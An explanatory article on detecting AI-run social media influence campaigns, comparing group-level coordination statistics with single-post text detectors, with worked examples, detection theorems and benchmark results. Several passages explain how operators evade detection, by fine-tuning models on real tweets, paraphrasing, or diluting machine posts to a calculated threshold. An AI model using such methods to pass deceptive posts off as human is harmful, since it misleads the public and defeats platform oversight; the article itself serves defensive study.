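# Detecting coordinated AI influence: group-level statistics compared with single-post detectors

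## Two ways to look for AI-run influence campaigns

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. On social media, governments and commercial firms run these operations through accounts that pose as ordinary people, and many now generate the posts with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Defenders can look for these campaigns with single-post detectors or group-level methods. A single-post detector is a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a given text. A group-level method analyses many posts or accounts together.

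Suppose an operator wants people to believe that a new water treatment plant is making children ill, and gives a language model 50 accounts to run. One account poses as a mother whose sons have had stomach aches since the plant opened. Another poses as a retired plumber who wouldn't give that water to his dog. A third, supposedly a school nurse, has noticed more absences. No two posts share a sentence. A single-post detector takes the mother's post and returns a score, say 0.4 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). That score is weak evidence, since the post is 30 words long and plenty of people write like that. Even a score of 0.99 wouldn't rule out that a real mother had asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint.

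An analyst who looks at all 50 accounts can also see that they were opened in the same fortnight and that 41 of them quoted the same local news story within three hours. The accounts have almost no followers and rarely post about anything but water. Each of these facts would be innocent in a single account, since people do join a site because they are angry about something, but 50 strangers would be unlikely to have them all in common.

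OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a real case, an operation that probably originated in China. From late 2025, a set of accounts on X posted variations on one false story, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and their lives had suffered as a result. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to a second set of accounts, which did post ChatGPT's output, because the first set kept amplifying the second and because accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. It then checked every account that had quoted that post, and all of them looked inauthentic, since they were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI was the target of the smear, so it is not a neutral judge, though X appears to have suspended the accounts on its own initiative. A test for machine writing would have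 settled little here, because either people or another company's model may have written the first set's posts.

Single-post detectors have two advantages. They work on a campaign's first post, whereas reposting patterns take time to build up. Anyone who has the text can also run one, but the platform often holds the best records of reposting patterns.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether an account is "fake" may be asking whether a machine wrote its posts, whether it acts in concert with other accounts, whether it deceives people about who runs it, or whether its posts are harmful. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, treats authenticity and harm as independent. The middle three rows below draw on its examples.

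| Case | Machine used? | Coordinated? | Deceptive about identity? | Harmful content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-native speaker who polishes her own posts with a chatbot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Activists who openly post together | No | Yes | No | No |
| Arab Spring protesters who hid their names from the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hate group whose members post as themselves | No | Yes | No | Yes |
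| The 50 water-plant accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For any two columns, the answers differ in at least one row, so the answer to one question can't be inferred from the answer to another. A single-post detector addresses only the first column, so even a perfect one would flag the non-native speaker but not the hate group.

Observers disagree most about harm. Mannocci and colleagues point out that a boycott may look harmful to the company and justified to its supporters. Deception also doesn't require false content. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, coordinated by the state-linked Russian organisation ANO Dialog, that targeted Americans with genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative. A fact-checker would have had no reason to dispute the articles just because of who was promoting them.

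Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the usual name for what platforms take down, combines the second and third questions. The accounts act together and mislead others about who they are or whether they are independent. Facebook, now Meta, introduced the term in July 2018 and first defined it as pages or people working together to mislead others about their identity or activities. In October 2019 it added the condition that fake accounts be central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, replaces fake accounts with "false identities" and also requires that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic.

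None of these versions mentions machine writing or falsehood. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explains that the company acts on what accounts do, regardless of who runs them or what they say. This means a platform doesn't have to decide which political claims are true, but the approach does not cover some organised mischief. In June 2020 teenagers used TikTok to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they never meant to attend, which left many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. A year later Facebook wrote a separate rule for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its policies and cause harm.

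### Posts, accounts, groups and communities

A detection method's output has to suit its intended use. A platform, for example, may need to decide about a post, an account, a group or a whole community. *Beyond Content* (2026) divides earlier research into studies of campaigns, coordinated groups and single accounts, and cautions that familiar terms such as "bot" do not match these categories exactly.

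A finding about one post can justify action on that post, such as labelling it as AI-generated, but it justifies little action against the author, who may be a non-native speaker whose writing the detector misclassified.

An account offers more evidence than a single post, including its age, posting rate and history. Filippo Menczer, an informatics professor at Indiana University who studies influence campaigns, suggested in October 2024 that platforms challenge accounts that post at very high rates to prove they are human. An innocent user can pass this check and keep posting, so platforms need less evidence to require it than to suspend an account. Some accounts also have no posts for a single-post detector to score. In its chapter on scams, Meta reports finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use.

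A platform needs evidence about the group to remove a whole network at once. This evidence can identify more accounts than a review of individual posts. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 were posting in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Moderators who reviewed only posts on that subject could have found at most 200 of these accounts. But one wrong inference about a group can affect everyone in it, including a real person who happened to share the same link at about the same time. Meta makes some allowance for this risk. It removes the fake accounts, Pages and Groups directly involved in an operation, but may leave alone the real communities that the operators targeted or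 co-opted.

A researcher can make a corpus-level estimate of the share of machine-written text in a whole community's posts, without labeling individual posts. If the estimate for a forum is 15%, its moderators might change the rules or recruit help, but the estimate would not give them grounds for banning any particular member.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose the 50 water-plant accounts are among 100,000 accounts that discuss the plant. The base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population, is then 0.05%. Suppose also that a method flags 45 of the 50, so its true-positive rate, the share of real targets it flags, is 90%. It also flags 1% of the innocent accounts, which is its false-positive rate. There are 99,950 innocent accounts, so it wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. Only 45 of the roughly 1,045 flagged accounts belong to the campaign, so the method's precision, the share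 of flagged accounts that are real targets, is about 4%.

The same method can look excellent in a laboratory because researchers often test on equal numbers of targets and non-targets. One dataset in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) contains 1,140 coordinated bots and 1,140 genuine human accounts. On that dataset, a method with the rates above would catch 1,026 bots and wrongly flag about 11 people, for a precision of 99%.

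Many papers report AUC instead, which is the chance that a method ranks a random target above a random non-target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing methods because it does not depend on the flagging threshold. It also does not depend on the base rate, so a method with a high AUC can still have a precision of 4% when targets are rare.

Companies' own figures need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, which cover content moderation in general, estimate that about one in ten removals was a mistake and that mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all content. Both can be true because the figures divide the same mistakes by different totals. The first is a share of removals and implies a precision of about 90%, while the second is a share of everything people posted, nearly all of which was never in danger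 of removal.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per post or per account. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts, and a platform acts on any account with at least one flagged post, then an innocent user with 20 posts has about an 18% chance of having their account acted on, assuming the errors are independent. On a live platform, nobody can measure the true-positive rate directly, because there is no list of the campaigns that a method missed. Reviewers can still work out the method's precision by checking the accounts it flagged.

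### From bots to coordination

Researchers first tried to identify individual bots, which are accounts run by software, by each account's own traits. This worked less well once operations mixed automated and human-run accounts, so researchers turned to the coordination between accounts, as *TeleTwin* (2026) recounts in its review of the field. Politics also encouraged this shift. After the disclosure that Russia's Internet Research Agency had exploited Facebook to influence the 2016 US presidential election, platforms came under pressure to explain what they were finding. Mannocci and colleagues date the surge in research to 2018, when Facebook coined its term for such coordination.

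Analysts can't observe coordination directly because operators hide their intent, so they look for accounts that act more alike than chance would explain. They often link these accounts into a network called a coordination graph. The evidence includes shared actions, which are reposts, links or hashtags that the same accounts have in common too often, and timing, when accounts repeatedly act within minutes of one another. Analysts also measure semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning, by comparing numerical representations of texts, which can match posts that have no wording in common. Stylistic homogeneity is unusually low variation in wording, structure or rhetoric across supposedly independent authors. Persuasive skill can also be a signal, if a set of accounts changes people's minds far more often than ordinary users do.

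It is hard to judge whether accounts act more alike than chance would explain, because independent users also act alike. Fans of a singer, for example, post the same hashtag in the same minute. Mannocci and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a well-defined null model, meaning an agreed account of how alike independent users would be. Many methods rely on rules of thumb for one platform or task, which makes their results hard to compare.

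Language models reopened the question because they weaken copied wording, the easiest of these signals to check. Copied wording still exposes some operators. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, describes a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets (false personas under someone else's control), six of which defended Nvidia's chief executive in nearly the same words. An operator with a language model can avoid such repetition by making each message a new paraphrase or translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes batches of short comments that one user generated with ChatGPT and that then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to be from different parts of the world.

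Judging accounts one at a time has also become harder. Menczer and his colleagues found a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to promote fake news sites and cryptocurrency scams, and he wrote in 2024 that text detectors at the time could not tell such bots from people. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* notes that these bots may look normal individually, but that as a group they post and interact in very similar ways.

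The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents for every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting. One Israeli firm, IntelEye, had about 1,000 working accounts, which posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. An analyst who grouped accounts by opinion would have split this network in two. The firm denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research.

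Meta found some use of generative AI in every influence network that it described in August 2026, but judged that behavioural detection remains effective. This judgement deserves some weight because Meta sees data that outsiders do not, but it is based on the networks that Meta caught.

Some experimental evidence suggests that campaigns run by AI agents will leave group traces. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which were assigned to promote a candidate and a hashtag. No human told the ten how to work together. When they were told only who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as strongly as when they held regular strategy votes. They interacted more densely with one another, their posts grew closer in meaning, and they re-shared the same material more in step. However, these agents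 were trying to spread their message widely, and a campaign would be harder to detect if its operator instructed the agents to keep their distance from one another.

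## What the mathematics says about one post and many

Suppose a trait of writing, such as a list of exactly three items, appears in 10% of the posts people write on a platform and 15% of the posts a language model writes there, and the two kinds of post are otherwise alike. A defender can then learn almost nothing from one post about whether the model wrote it. If half of all posts come from the model, a post with the trait has a 60% chance of being machine-written, and a post without it has a 49% chance.

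The total variation distance (TV) expresses this gap as a number from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, in how often the two sources produce a text from the set. In this example, the posts with the trait are the set with the largest difference, so TV is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. TV is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

### A ceiling for single posts

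Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that TV puts a ceiling on the AUC of every possible detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

In the proof, the posts that a detector flags form a set of texts, so the detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. AUC is the area under a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The area under the highest line that TV permits equals the right-hand side of the formula.

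For the trait example the ceiling is 0.549, where 0.5 is guessing, and a detector that only looks for the trait scores 0.525. With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.68. Catching 90% of machine-written posts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89, at which the two sources hardly overlap. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. When human and machine texts are equally common, the best detector errs at a rate of (1 − TV)/2, or 47.5% in the example. More training data can bring a detector closer to that rate but not below it.

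The ceiling falls as models imitate people better. If the next model used the trait in 12% of its posts, TV would drop to 0.02 and the ceiling to 0.52. At 10%, the trait would no longer distinguish the model's posts from people's.

Sadasivan and colleagues offer only thin evidence that real models are moving this way. Real text has too many possible sequences for anyone to calculate TV exactly, so they ran two simplified experiments. They trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or pieces of words), and they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human web text after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups. TV shrank as the models grew in both experiments. But a more capable model does not necessarily imitate people more closely. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out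 that a model built to help weak writers may write quite differently from them, and better. Shrinking TV is a greater concern for influence operations, because an operator can train a model to mimic one particular community.

### Many posts from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave the main reply to the ceiling. The ceiling applies to one observation, but a defender who suspects a Twitter account can usually read many of its posts. If the defender treats the whole batch as a single observation, the TV between human and machine batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows, and the AUC ceiling rises with it. The only exception is a model whose distribution is identical to the human one, since the TV then stays at zero for any number of posts.

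In 400 posts from one source, a person uses the trait about 40 times and the model about 60 times. The standard deviation, which measures how much these counts vary by chance, is about 6 for people and 7 for the model. By a bell-curve approximation, a defender who sets the threshold at 50 flags about 5% of human sources and 92% of AI sources. With 1,600 posts and a threshold of 200, the defender flags about 0.04% of human sources and 99.7% of AI sources. The error rates fall because the gap between the averages quadruples, from 20 to 80, while the chance variation only doubles.

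The sample-size theorem generalises this calculation. Let δ be the TV for a single post and ε the AUC that the defender wants. The number of posts, n, is then

n = Ω( (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε)) )

where Ω means "at least in proportion to". Halving the difference between the sources therefore quadruples the number of posts. The proof uses the same rule as the example, a count with a threshold halfway between the two averages, and arrives at n ≥ (1/δ²) · ln(2/(1 − ε)). For a δ of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.99 that is about 2,100 posts. Counting the trait gets there with about 470, because the formula has to cover less favourable cases too.

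Chakraborty and colleagues word the theorem as a requirement, but their proof shows only that this many posts is enough, and sometimes far fewer will do. If people never used the trait and the model used it in 5% of its posts, TV would still be 0.05, yet 60 of the model's posts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one conclusive example. The proof also assumes that the best detector reaches the AUC ceiling, which the trait detector above does not. Correcting for this raises the sufficient number by less than a factor of two, so the theorem's main lesson still holds.

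The result for many posts rests on assumptions that are hard to meet. All the posts must come from one source, either wholly human or wholly machine, and the best detector must know the distributions of both human and machine text. Each post must also be an independent draw, but real accounts return to the same subjects and repeat themselves. If an account publishes 40 different messages ten times each, its 400 posts provide only as much evidence as 40.

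A second theorem allows for posts that come in related bunches, but it requires a larger sample, and its proof works only if the dependence is weak. In the trait example, with bunches of ten posts, the weight of earlier posts in predicting the next one could be no more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection may well remain possible above that limit, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The experiments in the same paper fit the general idea. The AUC of detectors released by OpenAI rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages of news and Wikipedia text grew longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15 points, though longer passages still helped. In another test, a simple classifier went from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should lift 0.73 only to about 0.81, so the classifier probably gained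 from something else as well. None of these tests used batches of posts from real social media accounts.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, since one concerns what happens when the distributions move closer together and the other how much evidence a remaining gap can yield. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of the debate, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, that how much text one source supplies depends on the application. In an influence operation, the operator decides how much text each source supplies.

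### Which posts belong together

If each of the 50 water-plant accounts posts eight times, a single account shows the trait 1.2 times on average, against 0.8 for a real person, which is too small a difference to be useful. Together the accounts supply 400 posts, enough for the test above, but only if an analyst already knows which 50 accounts to combine. If the analyst instead pools all 100,000 accounts that discuss the plant, at eight posts each, people would produce about 80,000 posts with the trait. The campaign adds 20 to that number, which varies by about 270 from chance alone.

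Mixing human posts into the pool shrinks its difference from ordinary human writing, and the number of posts needed to detect that difference grows with the square of the reduction. If a tenth of the pool is AI-written, the trait rate is 10.5%. The difference is then a tenth of what it would be if the whole pool were AI-written, so the same separation takes about 100 times as many posts. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives the same square law for machine text with a human-like component.

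| AI-written share of the pool | Posts with the trait | Posts needed for about the same separation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 400 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 40,000 |
| 1% | 10.05% | 4,000,000 |

So grouping doesn't have to be perfect. A cluster in which half the posts belong to the campaign needs 1,600 posts, which is within reach. When only 10% of the posts belong to it, the defender must also know the human rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. If people in this community use the trait in 10.5% of their posts, an all-human pool looks exactly like a mixed one, and collecting more posts makes a false alarm more certain.

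A positive result on a mixed pool also doesn't identify the machine-written posts. Among the 40,000 posts in the third row, about 4,200 have the trait, and the model wrote only 600 of them. A moderator who removed all 4,200 would be wrong about six times out of seven. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) treats detecting a signal and locating it as separate problems. Estimating the machine-written share of a pool is a third problem, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) gives the standard mixture formula for it.

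Analysts have to group accounts using evidence other than the trait, such as timing, shared links or account creation dates, or the argument is circular. Among 100,000 ordinary people with eight posts each, about 3,800 will show the trait in three or more posts by chance. If an analyst grouped 50 of those people together, the trait would appear in at least 37.5% of the group's posts, even with no campaign behind them. Even independent evidence can produce false links when an analyst compares enough pairs of accounts.

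### Looking for a few strong signals

Counting a trait gives every post the same weight, which wastes evidence if a few posts stand out sharply. Higher Criticism is a statistical test for that situation. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2023) uses it to find human edits scattered through a machine-written article. The method scores each sentence by how surprising a language model finds its words, then converts the score to a P-value, the chance that the article's presumed author would write a sentence at least that unusual. Higher Criticism tests for a surplus of small P-values. Among 1,000 ordinary posts, about ten should have a P-value below 0.01. If 30 do, something is probably wrong, even if the other 970 look normal and the average has barely moved.

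Kashtan and Kipnis describe detecting machine text hidden in mostly human text as the mirror image of their problem, and they expect many of their insights to carry over. Detection would be harder on social media for two reasons. They could calibrate their scores on text from one known model, whereas a defender would have to calibrate on the writing of a whole community. They also excluded sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because the score did not work on them, and many posts are that short.

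Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that Higher Criticism performs as well as the best possible test across a wide class of problems in which a small part of a collection differs from the rest. The smallest part it can detect depends on how extreme the evidence in that part is. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no trait, because every post with the trait provides the same evidence, so the hundredfold penalty remains.

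The gain is clearer for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, studied watermarked text that people have partly rewritten. They assume that as the number of tokens n grows, the share of tokens still carrying the watermark shrinks as n^(−p), and the model's freedom to choose each word, which the watermark depends on, shrinks as n^(−q). The best test succeeds on long texts if q + 2p < 1. Tests that add up the evidence from every token need q + p < 1/2. For 10,000 tokens and a q of 0.2, ignoring constant factors, the best test can work when about 2.5% of the tokens still carry the watermark, while a test that adds up the evidence needs about 6%.

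A defender who holds the watermark's key knows exactly what statistics to expect from unmarked text, whoever wrote it. Without a watermark to test for, the defender has no such baseline, and a campaign's operator can choose a model that doesn't add one.

### When the operator chooses the dilution

So far the other posts in the pool have been ordinary human posts, which shrink the difference but never remove it. An operator who picks the filler can do better. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, allow an adversary to replace a share ε of the model's tokens with anything at all, and they find the exact point at which detection becomes impossible:

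ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D₀)

For each human writer, there is a largest ratio of the model's probability for a token to the writer's. D₀ is the logarithm of the smallest of these ratios across writers. The theorem is about tokens in a text, but the arithmetic also works for posts. In the trait example the ratio is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, so the limit is one third. An operator who replaces a random third of the model's posts with posts that lack the trait lowers the trait's rate from 15% to exactly 10%. After that, checking more posts for the trait does not help detection.

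This is an exception to the claim that detection is always possible with enough samples, but it requires the operator's posts to match human writing in every respect that a defender might measure. A second trait that appears three times as often in the model's writing as in people's would raise the limit to at least two thirds. For cases short of the limit, Li and colleagues construct a test whose error rates approach zero as the text grows. The test caps how strongly any one token can count as evidence of a human author, so a few planted oddities can't outweigh the rest of the text.

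### People who write like the model

The limit depends on the human writer closest to the model, not the average one. If some people use the trait in 12% of their posts, the operator needs to replace only a fifth of the model's output to hide among them.

The same people are in danger from the detector. Consider a group who naturally use the trait in 15% of their posts, perhaps because they learned English from the same textbook. With 400 posts each and a threshold of 50, the defender flags 92% of them, exactly the rate for the model. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, proves the general rule for university essays:

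false-positive rate for a group ≥ true-positive rate − TV(group, AI)

No improvement in the detector changes this. Garland also describes a hypothetical university where the writing of 10% of students is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the model's. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays there must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all honest essays. Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured the real overlap, so the example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't estimate its size at any actual university.

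These results cover one document from an unknown writer, and Garland suggests collecting several samples from each student as one way around this limit. More samples help if they establish how that student normally writes, but they can do harm if the defender still compares everyone with the average person. People who use the trait in 14% of their posts, slightly less often than the model does, have an 81% chance of being flagged after 400 posts and a 96% chance after 1,600. Separating them from the model on this trait would take a threshold between 14% and 15% and about 25 times as many posts as before.

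Chakraborty and colleagues argue the opposite: people write in so many ways that a model will struggle to match the human distribution exactly, which leaves a difference to detect. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different comparisons, since a model's writing can be easy to distinguish from human writing as a whole even if it is impossible to distinguish from that of one group of people. Garland's comparison matters more for decisions about individual accounts, because a ban applies to a particular person, who doesn't write like the average of all people.

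### When machine-written posts are rare

A low base rate hurts single-post detectors just as it hurt the account-flagging method in the water-plant example. A detector with the same true-positive rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 1% would make 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones on a million posts if the model wrote 1% of them. Even a detector this good requires the TV of 0.89 mentioned above. Flagging every post with the trait would give 1,500 correct flags and 99,000 wrong ones.

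A detector's percentage score has the same weakness. Schnell points out that a score of 98% means a 98% probability of machine authorship only if the developer calibrated the score for a population with the right share of machine-written text.

Combining each account's posts can overcome the problem that AI accounts are rare. Suppose that the million posts come from 2,500 accounts with 400 posts each, and that a model runs 25 of those accounts. The threshold of 50 catches 23 of the 25 but also wrongly flags about 124 people. Raising it to 60 cuts the wrong flags to about one but misses half the AI accounts. With 1,600 posts per account, a threshold of 200 catches practically all 25 and still wrongly flags only about one person.

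That last result holds only if every innocent account uses the trait in 10% of its posts. If 50 of the 2,475 innocent accounts use it in 15% of their posts, the defender flags them too, and precision falls from about 96% to about 33%.

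## Tests of detectors that judge a single post

The last few calculations assumed a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Some commercial detectors beat those figures on passages of several hundred words, but most of the detectors that researchers have tested on tweet-length posts fall far short of them. In the main test of posts from a model trained on real tweets, a well-known commercial detector did no better than guessing.

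### How the detectors work

One family of detectors scores a post by how probable its words are. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one, usually a likely one. The detector runs the post through a language model and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. For example, after "I wouldn't give that water to my", "dog" is likely and "ferret" is not. People choose unlikely words more often than models do, so a post made up almost entirely of likely words is some evidence that a model wrote it.

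Some passages are hard to predict whoever writes them. Fast-DetectGPT allows for this by comparing each token with a typical choice at that point in the text. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, give the formula:

d = Σ(ℓₜ − μₜ) / √(Σνₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the log-probability of the token that appears at position t, μₜ is the average log-probability of the tokens that a reference model would put there, and νₜ is the variance around that average. A high d suggests that a machine wrote the text.

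Binoculars measures how hard a text is for one language model to predict, then divides that by how hard a second model's predicted words are for the first to predict. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. An unusual subject makes any text harder to predict, but it tends to raise both numbers, so the ratio changes less than either.

Neither method needs labelled examples, but both need a threshold, and a poorly chosen one can make their results unreliable. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that on RAID, a large general benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flags 23.2% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95.

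To train a classifier, a developer collects texts labelled "human" or "machine" and adjusts a neural network, often a small language model called RoBERTa, until its outputs match the labels. The developer doesn't specify which features to use, so the network learns whatever separates the two sets of texts, which may include accidental differences in how the developer collected them.

Commercial services mostly build on the same idea with more data. Emi and Spero (2024), of Pangram Labs, describe a training method that starts with human texts the classifier wrongly flags. A language model writes a counterpart to each one, and the classifier trains on both so that it learns to tell them apart. The research group Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as another trained classifier, and GPTZero as relying on how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies across the text. All three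 products are closed, so outsiders can only submit texts and see the results.

### Why short posts are hard

The formula for Fast-DetectGPT implies that short posts are harder to classify than long articles. Suppose that machine-written tokens score 0.15 standard deviations higher than human ones on average. As with the trait counts in the previous section, this gap grows relative to chance variation as the text gets longer, here in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. For a post of 25 tokens, the gap between human and machine scores is 0.75 standard deviations, and the AUC is about 0.70 if the scores follow bell curves. For an article of 625 tokens, the gap is 3.75 standard deviations, and the AUC is above 0.99.

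Informal writing makes a single post harder to judge. Typos, slang, names and hashtags are improbable words, and two or three of them can determine a short post's score. They are also easy to imitate. A trained classifier can learn how people write on a particular platform, but what it learns may not apply to another platform or another model's output.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, measured how message length affects detection on Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.615 on messages of up to 50 characters to 0.780 on those above 150, while the AUC of a classifier trained on matching data rose from 0.920 to 0.990. Pangram, a detector vendor, also lists sufficient length among the conditions under which its product works best in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*.

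### A test built around influence operations

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, modelled their test on what a reasonably competent operator would do. They sampled 1,000 human tweets on each of 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all from before March 2022. They then generated 505,159 English posts with two versions of GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. Some posts were reworked human tweets, while for others the model received only a topic and a stance, which is closer to how a campaign would work.

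The researchers also fine-tuned each model by training it further on ordinary tweets about random subjects, which cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. Afterwards, the models' posts were closer to human ones on almost every linguistic feature measured. For example, unmodified GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, but fine-tuning almost eliminated both differences.

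The researchers first compared eight detection methods under ideal conditions: six scores based on word probabilities, Binoculars, and a RoBERTa classifier. They trained the classifier on the generator's own posts and set the other methods' thresholds on matching data. They then tried four detectors off the shelf, as a defender with no inside knowledge would have to. The table shows results for posts that GPT-4o wrote from a topic and a stance. Humans wrote half the test posts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

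| Detector | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, fine-tuned GPT-4o | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, GPT-4o | Same, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on the generator's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% | 100% | 12.9% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% | 85.8% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT Detector | 55.1% | 51.0% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Binoculars, off the shelf | 56.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, off the shelf | 38.0% | 51.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

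The true-positive rates matter more than the accuracies when machine-written posts are rare. In a million posts of which GPT-4o wrote 1%, GPTZero would correctly flag about 8,600 and wrongly flag 9,900 human posts, which might be tolerable if a person reviews every flag. With a fine-tuned GPT-4o, it would correctly flag only about 50, still with 9,900 wrong flags. That is fewer than the roughly 100 a moderator would find by picking the same number of posts at random.

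Fine-tuning lowered GPTZero's detection rate, and so did having unmodified GPT-4o write variations on an existing human tweet. GPTZero caught only 12.2% of these variations at the same false-positive rate.

The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the researchers deleted all @mentions and links. The fine-tuned models were bad at producing realistic ones, and the researchers argued that a competent operator could add them separately. When mentions and links are left in, the ideal classifier's accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o rises from 71.6% to 79.2%, so a careless operator would be somewhat easier to catch.

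People did little better than the automated detectors. Of 250 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 130 judged a mix of human and GPT-4o tweets, and 120 judged a mix of human tweets and tweets from the fine-tuned model. Average accuracy was 61.2% in the first group and 53.9% in the second. Participants expected AI tweets to be formal, generic and full of emojis, which helped them spot GPT-4o's tweets but misled them about the fine-tuned model's.

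These averages probably understate what a skilled reader can do. The researchers discarded the answers of 94 participants who failed to recognise giveaways such as a tweet that began "As an AI assistant". Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about experienced users, but their participants read articles, which offer far more evidence than a tweet.

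### Access to the operator's model

An accuracy of 71.6% means that fine-tuned GPT-4o still writes differently from people, with a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between its posts and theirs. But the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled posts from the same model it was tested on, and an operator has no reason to share such posts.

Dawkins and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on posts from other models. A "sibling" here is a model fine-tuned from the same original on a different amount of the same data.

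| Model to be caught | Trained on its own posts | Trained on a sibling's posts | Trained on the original model's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 1 billion parameters | 86.4% | 78.2% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 71.9% | 69.4% | 50.5% |

The last column matters most because anyone can generate posts with the original model. A classifier trained on those posts presumably learns the obvious features, such as the emojis, which fine-tuning removes. The remaining differences are subtler and partly specific to each model.

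The paper treats even a sibling model as a poor substitute for the target, which seems slightly too pessimistic. For fine-tuned GPT-4o, using the sibling instead of the target loses only 2.5 points, so a defender who builds imitations of the operator's model could keep much of the limited signal. But the siblings were trained on the same tweets as the target, and a real defender wouldn't know which tweets the operator used. An accuracy of 69% on balanced data is also far too low for finding rare posts.

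Detectors based on word probabilities also do worse when they can't use the probabilities of the model that wrote the posts. On the small Llama model's posts, Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.815 with that model's own probabilities and 0.690 with those of a closely related model. The researchers couldn't obtain probabilities for the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on more data, and no substitute model gave an AUC above 0.534 on its posts.

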